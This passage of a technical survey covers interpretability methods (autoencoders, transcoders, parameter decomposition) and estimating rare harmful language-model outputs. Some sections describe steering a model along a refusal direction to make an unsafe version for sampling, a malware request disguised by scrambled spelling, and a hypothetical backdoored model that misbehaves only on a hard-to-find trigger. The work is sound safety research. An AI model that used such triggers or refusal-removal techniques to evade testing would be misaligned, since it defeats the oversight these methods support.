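### Random weights and symmetric inputs

On the contest's random networks, analysis beats sampling by a wide margin at 16 layers of width 1,024, but no published analytic method beats sampling at 32 layers of width 256. The 32-layer result is only weak evidence against ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm, because entrants had only about two months to look for one.

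Little of this carries over to trained networks. The evenly spread inputs work because a standard normal distribution favors no direction, which isn't true of photographs or text. The exact averaging over length fails if a network has constant terms, as many trained networks do. The analytic entries rely on random weights to keep the higher-order statistics small, and many also contain constants fitted to other random networks. 504aldo fitted 16 multipliers on eight networks, and Pepper trained the learned parts of the sampling-free entry on 499,000 networks.

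The contest's budget includes the computation needed to apply a method but not F, the computation needed to find it, so this fitting doesn't count. Leaving it out is reasonable for random networks, because one set of constants works for all networks of the same shape. But a developer with a single trained model has no large population of similar models to fit constants on. Fitted constants also do little to explain a network, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* list them, along with heavy sampling, among the approaches ARC is less interested in rewarding.

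ARC also thought it would be harder to build a contest around trained networks, because entrants could use unlimited computation beforehand to train a program that estimates the average output from the weights. ARC expected such a program to be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat.

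## How much of a language model current explanations capture

The estimators that beat sampling on wide random networks don't work on language models, which have trained weights, attention layers and text as input. Researchers who study language models usually rewrite a model's activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts, then measure how much of the model's behavior the rewritten version reproduces. In most cases this version takes more computation to run than the original.

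### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate the concepts again. Given the activations x at some point in the model, it computes (leaving aside one constant)

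$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

where σ sets all but a few entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is an approximate reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ close to x. An autoencoder usually has thousands or millions of features, of which perhaps 50 to 250 are active on any one token. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas.

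An autoencoder describes activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same design but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. Researchers call a model with such substitutes a replacement model.

The simplest score for these methods is the share of variance explained, which compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average. A high score doesn't guarantee similar behavior, because the model may rely heavily on the small part the reconstruction misses. A more direct test is to substitute the reconstruction for the original during a forward pass and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

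### GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced that one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

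The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% is the loss when every activation at the layer is set to zero. Zeroing the activations makes the model's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted needs more arithmetic than GPT-4 alone. A smaller model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would have the same loss as this altered GPT-4. By the usual rule that the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model would have about a third of GPT-4's weights, so each forward pass would take about a third of the arithmetic. Neither the smaller model nor the altered GPT-4 would necessarily make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

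Larger autoencoders leave less variance unexplained, but only down to a limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained variance, with one term that shrinks as features are added and another that does not. With 128 active features, the formula puts the unexplained share at about 23% for an autoencoder with 16 million features and 18% for one with unlimited features. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's activations may contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary of features could describe efficiently.

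### Bits and arithmetic

Another way to score an explanation is by its description length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the autoencoder's decoder. For each active feature, the sender has to name the feature and give its strength. With D features in total, L active ones and B bits for each strength, the message needs about

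$$L\,(B + \log_2 D) \ \text{bits per token.}$$

Their example is an autoencoder for GPT-2 small with 25,000 features, 65 of them active. With 7 bits for the strength of each active feature, the full description takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The autoencoder therefore compresses the activations almost fourfold while explaining 93% of their variance.

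Most of this saving comes from allowing a 7% error. A standard result in information theory shows that about 1,470 bits are enough to send 768 independent, normally distributed numbers with that much error. An ordinary code could therefore match the autoencoder even if the activations had no pattern. The autoencoder's advantage is that a person can interpret each of its features separately, a property that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity.

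Description length also penalizes dictionaries that are too fine-grained. An autoencoder could be perfectly sparse if it had a separate feature for every possible text, but specifying which feature is active would then take many bits. (For texts of 128 tokens, the published figure is 13,993 bits, but the formula gives about 2,006.) On images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders memorized whole digits, and denser ones used small fragments.

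But a short description can take a lot of computation to use. GPT-2's activations depend only on the text, and specifying one token from its vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits. The text therefore describes the activations exactly, in about 1/90 as many bits as the autoencoder uses, but recovering the activations from the text requires running GPT-2.

### Anthropic's replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and left 11.5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active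 per token, and left 21.7% unexplained.

The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Small errors build up because each layer of the replacement works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

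Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement, measured on 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks it studies. The two figures come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so the higher one isn't evidence that replacement models have improved.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model and record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction. They add these differences to the reconstructions as "error nodes" and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match doesn't show that the corrected model can predict behavior, because its corrections come from the run it is supposed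 to explain.

Researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. In one graph they present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. When the graph for the same prompt is made with a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traces back to the prompt. A more lenient score, which counts each step that features explain, is 80% for the first graph and 78% for the second. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of behavior by a further 20%.

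Error nodes sometimes dominate the graph. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Copying the attention patterns also leaves out the computation that produced them. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. For multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter of the right answer but not how it determined which answer was right.

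Interventions are a stricter test. If the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original, changing a feature should have the same effects in both. One layer after a change, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a squared error about 40% as large as the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. That figure is the researchers' impression, not a measured success rate. They add that even the successes show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says the analysis takes a few hours of work, even for a short prompt.

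### Decomposing the weights

More recent methods work on the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed each attention and MLP matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. They trained the decomposition to favor pieces that the model needs on few inputs, and to keep the output nearly the same when an adversary removed any combination of pieces supposedly unnecessary for the input.

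About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. The loss depends on what happens to the other pieces.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
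| Only the pieces with importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

The decomposition covers every layer, so 12% is a better result than the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10% for one layer, though the models differ too much in size for a close comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that their method gave a lower loss than transcoders on the same model with the same number of active parts. When they trained and scored all the methods on matching objectives, their method no longer had a consistent lead, but it did less badly than the others when the test differed from the training objective.

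After an adversary had searched for harmful combinations of removals for 20 steps, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40. Some sets of "unnecessary" pieces therefore can't be removed together without changing the model's predictions. The researchers acknowledge that knowing which weights matter on an input is only part of an explanation, since the pieces interact through the model's nonlinear functions.

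Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained new models to be easier to understand. They forced most of the weights to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits in these models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

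Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect better software to help but doubt that the gap will ever close. They have also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, which became more likely to use the other kind of mark. This early experiment covered two tasks.

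### Is any explanation cheaper to run than the model?

Papers on these methods rarely report how much arithmetic it takes to apply an explanation. Except for the weight-sparse figure, the numbers in this table are rough estimates based on published model sizes and training compute.

| Explanation | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small | The model up to that layer, plus 16% of a full pass |
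| Autoencoders on all 12 layers | The model, plus about 190% of a full pass |
| Cross-layer transcoder for a Gemma 2 model | About 25 times the model's, or 2 times with better software |
| Parameter decomposition | The model, plus a second network that selects the pieces |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times that of a comparable ordinary model |

An autoencoder needs the model's activations as input, so it cannot reduce the computation needed to produce them. A cross-layer transcoder could, because it replaces the MLPs. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 2.6 billion weights, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs. That is 380 billion FLOPs per token, and the transcoder's forward pass accounts for about a third of them, or 127 billion. The model's own forward pass takes about 5 billion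 per token.

Most of the transcoder's arithmetic multiplies by features that are zero. Software that skipped these multiplications could reduce the total by up to a factor of 13, to about 10 billion FLOPs. The remaining arithmetic checks whether each of the 2 million features is active. The replacement model also has to run the original's attention layers. In the break-even formula, a is therefore larger than r, and no number of uses would save enough arithmetic to offset the training, which takes as much as 73 billion forward passes.

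Analyzing one prompt with error nodes takes far more computation than running the model. It requires a run of the original model, then a backward pass for each active feature to trace influence from that feature back to earlier layers. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token would need about 2,000 backward passes, although researchers can reduce this number by tracing only the most influential features.

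Parameter decomposition comes closest to a large reduction in computation. Multiplying by only the 205 necessary pieces would take at most 1.6 million FLOPs per token, compared with 57 million for the matrices they come from. The computation for the whole forward pass would fall by only about 41%, because the decomposition does not cover the large matrix that produces the scores for each possible next token. However, the network that selects the 205 pieces takes the original model's activations as input, so the original model has to run first. A fast way to select the pieces from the text alone would remove the need to run it, but the predictions would be no better than those of a model trained with 12% of the compute.

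One method could already save a little computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the 50 or so most active neurons in an MLP layer and trained a single matrix to correct the layer's output. Choosing the neurons requires two of the layer's three matrix multiplications, but the third then takes almost no computation. In Gemma 3 4B, this would save about a quarter of the layer's arithmetic, even after adding the correction matrix. Because the output is approximate, the fair comparison would be with ordinary methods of compressing models.

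No published explanation appears to reproduce a language model's general behavior accurately with less arithmetic than the model uses. Circuits for single tasks can use much less arithmetic. The nine-connection circuit takes a handful of operations, but so does the rule "close a string with the mark that opened it", which requires no knowledge of the network.

A task circuit is more useful for prediction when the model doesn't follow the obvious rule for the task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that one sparse model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both inputs made the full model close lists incorrectly, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. A researcher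 needed about a day to interpret each circuit.

All of these explanations also have to be run once per input. A researcher using a replacement model to estimate an average or the probability of a rare event would still have to sample from it, just as from the original, and the replacement's errors would affect the estimate.

### Is the remainder noise?

If the unexplained part of the activations were harmless noise, leaving it out would hardly change the model's predictions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this and other ideas on hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They tried to predict each autoencoder's error from the model's activations with a linear formula, which they fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on 97,000 others.

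The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. It predicted the error's size better, explaining 70–95% of the variance for most autoencoders. It could not predict noise unrelated to the activations. Adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back into the model reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out either part makes the model perform worse.

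Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee that autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that the errors did no more damage than random changes that resembled the difference between two real activations, so in that respect the errors act more like meaningful changes than like noise.

However, some of the unexplained variance seems irrelevant to behavior, so its size is a poor guide to how much it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons left more variance unexplained than transcoders and gave predictions further from the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they added a correction matrix. The corrected neurons still left much more variance unexplained than transcoders, but their predictions were closer to the original model's. Additions that reduced the unexplained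 variance did not improve the predictions.

### Undiscovered structure

The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as autoencoders get larger, as expected if it consists partly of features they have not yet learned. Some of these features were rare in the training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examined autoencoders trained on web text and found that their errors on computer code contained clear patterns related to whitespace. The autoencoders could have represented these patterns but were trained on too little code to learn them.

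*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known. In one test, the best of four designs recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. In a simpler test with 3,200 features, one design reconstructed the data well but recovered only three features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features.

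Circuits for GPT-2's two-name task miss most of the model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in one automated search, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, so the original circuit had left out components that help cause errors. But even when errors made up 38.4% of the examples used in the search, as in a Gemma model answering science questions, the circuits reproduced them less reliably than correct answers.

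### Artifacts of the method

Part of the remainder may come from forcing activations into a form that doesn't suit them. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 2, the part of the error they could not predict linearly stayed about the same size when they added features to the autoencoder but kept the number of active features fixed. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on this part and 54% when trained on the predictable part. A better algorithm for choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but barely affected this part.

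These results suggest that larger dictionaries alone will not remove the predictable error, but they do not show where it comes from. It could be structure that a sum of a few features cannot express, or something the autoencoder introduces. The autoencoder's output predicts half of this error's variance, which seems to favor the second explanation, but the researchers caution that the error is by definition partly a function of that output. They did rule out shrinkage as the whole explanation. Autoencoders tend to make reconstructions too short, here by about 10%, but the predictable error points in a quite different direction from the activations.

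A sparse autoencoder's features can be artifacts even when it reconstructs the data perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct data that vary along a single direction v. For example, two features can point 80 degrees to either side of v, so that their sideways parts cancel when both are active. Removing one of them leaves an error about eight times as large as the original signal in squared terms, although the data have no sideways component. A researcher who tested that feature by ablation would conclude that it was extremely important.

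Real transcoders show signs of the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and that these copies account for over half of feature activity in the later layers of several models. The copies reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start, and they account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer. The other features vary more between runs and stay closer to their random starting values, but some of them represent real patterns that single neurons miss. For 76% of a set of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best neuron did so for almost none.

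Autoencoders differ less in where they make errors than in which features they learn. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the size of a small autoencoder's error on a token is a good predictor of a large one's. It is still unknown what makes those tokens' activations hard to describe with a few features.

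## Forecasting language-model behavior from internals

Measuring a few things inside a model may be enough to predict how often it will produce a certain word, or whether it will get a question right, even without a full explanation of the model. Several groups have made and checked such forecasts. Many were informative, but the researchers usually had to run the model, often thousands of times, to make them.

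### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tested low probability estimation on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The task is to estimate how often a model will rank a particular token as the most likely next token. The inputs are strings of about 20 to 35 tokens, most of them drawn independently at random. They come in eight types, including hexadecimal strings, English words in random order, and scraps of Python code that end in a colon.

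Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method a budget of 65,536 runs. In that many runs, plain sampling would miss even the most common of these tokens about half the time.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. If p is the original distribution of inputs and q is the one they draw from instead, then

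$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here M(x) is the model's top-ranked output on input x, t is the target, and the last factor is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, a match on that input counts as a thousandth of a match. The simpler method uses gradients to find tokens that tend to raise the target's score at each position, then draws those tokens more often. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the target's score only in combination. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

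Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the final activations, just before the matrix that turns them into a score for each token. It splits each activation into a part that points toward the target token and a part that contains everything else. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial activations. QLD calculates the share of these that would produce the target, using sorting to avoid checking them one by one. A cruder version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

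Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat its cruder version. That cruder version was barely better than using the best single constant as the estimate for every token, which Wu and Hilton treat as equivalent to plain sampling.

The winning methods have to find inputs that produce the target. Testers who can find them don't need an explanation of the model, and developers can add them to the training data, a standard technique called adversarial training. These methods fail when such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability, about 2^−256. QLD can also estimate the probability of a target without finding an input that produces it, which is why Wu and Hilton remained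 interested in it. But QLD still needs thousands of runs, and it uses no knowledge of how the model computed its final activations.

### A reversed ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, got a different ranking on the same benchmark. They fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate. They also left out a step in which Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because the true probabilities are what the methods are meant to estimate. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero, which importance sampling often gives for the rarest tokens, with small positive numbers.

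Parulekar and Liu's own method searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with altered copies of those kept, and repeats this until the activations produce the target. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimated probability, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds. The table gives average penalties (lower is better) under a scoring rule that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

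| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, simpler method | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Search among activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

None of these scores is good. Under this rule, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m scores about 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 3 for a factor of ten and 16.2 for a factor of 100. All the true probabilities are within a factor of 100 of one in ten million, so guessing one in ten million for every token would score at most 16.2, better than every average in the table. Someone studying a new model wouldn't know this range in advance. Wu and Hilton's adjustment in effect built it into every method, and their methods then beat the best constant guess. So the estimates help separate likelier tokens from less likely ones, but the raw numbers can be wrong by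 a factor of hundreds.

The search among activations also takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOPs per estimate. On the two-layer model, the simpler importance sampler uses 2.3 × 10^13 FLOPs for all its runs. By that count, one search takes as much computation as roughly 8 million plain runs, which would estimate a one-in-100,000 probability to within about 11%, so the search can only be worthwhile for rarer targets. QLD needs about a seventh of the importance sampler's arithmetic for each target, plus one set of model runs that all the targets share, so it saves computation when there are many targets to estimate on the same inputs.

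### Is good low probability estimation possible?

These experiments are much simpler than the behavior that worries people. They use strings of independent tokens, unlike real prompts, and look for a single bad token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton point out that the method could in principle cover more complicated behavior, such as writing buggy code, if a second model judged each output.

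One critic of ARC's agenda, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can estimate such probabilities well. An example is the probability that a chatbot's reply to ten random dictionary words ends with a death threat, given that the reply is at least 100 words long. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and it is hard to see how any method could add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

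The relevant facts may also lie outside the model. If a model misbehaves only on prompts that are untrue, unkind and unnecessary, its failure rate depends on how often real prompts have all three properties, and the weights may contain no information about that. ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows". For instance, a model waiting for a chance to misbehave presumably has some expectation of when the chance will come. The critic spent a year at ARC without finding a clear meaning for this standard, and adds that reading a model's expectations is a different problem from adding up probabilities over many inputs.

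Another reply is that the estimate could be a useful training signal even if it isn't accurate. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, tried something similar with a small recurrent network. Ordinary training can't increase accuracy directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same. Wu therefore derived a smooth estimate of the accuracy from the network's structure and trained the network to increase it, which often worked better than using the standard loss. The critic thinks the idea is promising for rare failures too, but worries that training would lower the estimate without reducing the actual risk.

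Neither reply helps with a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can yet factor, because any test distribution written today would give those factors a negligible probability. ARC accepts this and expects to need more sophisticated methods.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

Internals have been more useful for improving sampling than for replacing it. Angell and colleagues estimated how often a chat model answers a given request harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness.

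To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They found a direction associated with refusal by comparing the model's average activations on two sets of examples, then shifted its activations along that direction to make it refuse less. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and used importance weights to correct for the change. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

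Computation falls by less than the number of samples does. Calculating each weight requires the answer's probability under both versions of the model, so a sample can take two runs instead of one. In that case, computation would fall by a factor of 5 to 10. It is also unclear how much interpretability contributes, since Angell and colleagues note that prompting or fine-tuning could also produce an unsafe version.

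The unsafe version must also give the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) looks for a version that makes every harmful answer more likely by a similar factor. If the unsafe version rarely gives one kind of harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a single heavily weighted sample will make it far too high.

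### Extrapolating from sampled outputs

Developers can also forecast rare behavior without looking inside the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful output, then extrapolated to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. If p is a query's probability of producing the output, they define a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the most dangerous queries

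$$\psi_n \approx c + d\,\ln n$$

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and c and d are constants. They fit the line to the ten highest scores.

The exponent of p therefore shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−5, the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, so the forecast is about 10^−4.2 for 10,000 queries and about 10^−3.5 for 100,000.

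Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution had an average error of about a factor of 250. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

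In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes only one forward pass. A real harmful answer could be worded in many ways, and Angell and colleagues' estimates cover all of them. The two methods therefore work well together, because internals help measure each query and extrapolation covers the queries nobody has tried.

Both methods depend on the choice of test queries. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.0015. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the set at random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same requests. Forecasting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

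### Reading a model's rule from its attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used models' internals to forecast their behavior on a new kind of input. They trained 270 tiny transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. For the test, the researchers held out strings like "())(", which has equal numbers in the wrong order, because the two rules give different answers on them.

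Li and colleagues examined the models' attention only on ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head consistently distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did. The forecast missed about a third of the models that followed the rule, because they had no such head. In a second experiment, they made a similar forecast for 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Of the models predicted to follow the rule, 76% did, and the forecast identified 85% of all the models that followed it.

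A few facts about how each model was built and trained predicted its rule even better. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
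| Attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The attention heads gave better predictions than the other predictor only for models with a combination of depth and weight decay that was not in that predictor's training data. Weight decay is a setting that keeps weights small during training.

The heads could predict the behavior without causing it. For one common type, removing the attention pattern made the models follow the nesting rule more often. An explanation can therefore fail an ablation test and still give good forecasts.

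These forecasts saved no computation. Li and colleagues had to run each model on ordinary strings to see its attention, and running it on a few strings like "())(" would have shown which rule it followed. Such a forecast would be valuable if testers couldn't produce inputs that reveal the rule, but here anyone who knows the two rules can write one in seconds.

### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

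Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a model's answers would be correct. They chose five tasks whose mechanisms were already at least partly known. In one, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits, which it does by comparing the price with each limit separately. Their best method copies the activations that carry such intermediate results into runs on other prompts and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the model is probably using its normal mechanism, and the answer is more likely to be correct.

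On familiar prompts, methods based on the mechanism predicted whether the model's answers were correct about as well as the model's own confidence did, or slightly better. Huang and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. On these prompts, their best method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. This method takes more computation than running the model, because it needs the model's answer and several more runs. But it helps predict whether the answer is correct, which the answer alone doesn't reveal.

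Probes for correctness often read the activations at the last token of the prompt, so they can make a prediction before the model has written anything. Huang and colleagues compared probes of this general kind with methods based on the mechanism, and found that the probes were less reliable on the changed prompts.

Reading a probe after the prompt, before the model writes its answer, can save a lot of computation when the answer is long. At Kimi K3's 208 billion FLOPs per token, processing a 200-token prompt and writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 250 trillion FLOPs. Processing the prompt alone takes about 42 trillion, which is 83% less. For a 20,000-token answer, the saving is 99%. The probe itself needs almost no arithmetic. If training it required 10,000 complete answers of 1,000 tokens each, the break-even formula shows that 12,000 uses on prompts with answers of that length would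 recover the computation spent on training.

The probe predicts only one property, such as whether the model will refuse, and it will sometimes be wrong. When estimating an average, such as the refusal rate, researchers can correct for the probe's errors by letting the model finish some of the answers. If the probe's readings correlate at 0.9 with the true outcomes, applying it to 16,900 prompts and finishing the answers to 3,650 of them gives an estimate as accurate as finishing 10,000 answers without the probe. With 1,000-token answers, this takes about 40% less computation.

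### Small copies of the model

A smaller, distilled copy of the model could predict the whole answer, often with less computation than a probe. A copy with a tenth of the weights could read the 200-token prompt and write the 1,000-token answer with as much arithmetic as the original model needs for 120 tokens. Using the probe requires running the original model on all 200 tokens of the prompt, so it takes less computation than the copy only if the answer is longer than 1,800 tokens. The draft models used in speculative decoding could make similar predictions on their own.

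For short answers, a probe or an explanation is therefore worth using only if it is more accurate than a copy trained to imitate the model. A simpler alternative is a small classifier that uses only the prompt's text. Both substitutes may be hard to outperform for common behavior on familiar prompts, because developers can train them on as many of the original model's answers as they can collect.

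A model's internals are more likely to help predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. A copy trained on examples of the original model's behavior may not match the original in situations the examples don't cover. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the advantage of knowing the mechanism appeared mainly after the prompts changed.

Internals can also help find inputs worth testing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes using them to write difficult tests for a particular model. Its example is a translation model that must choose a gender for the words it writes. The known results could be explained by the model relying on the person's profession or by it representing gender directly. These explanations predict different translations for some unusual sentences, so running the model on a few of those would show which explanation is wrong.

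## What an unexplained remainder means for auditing capable models

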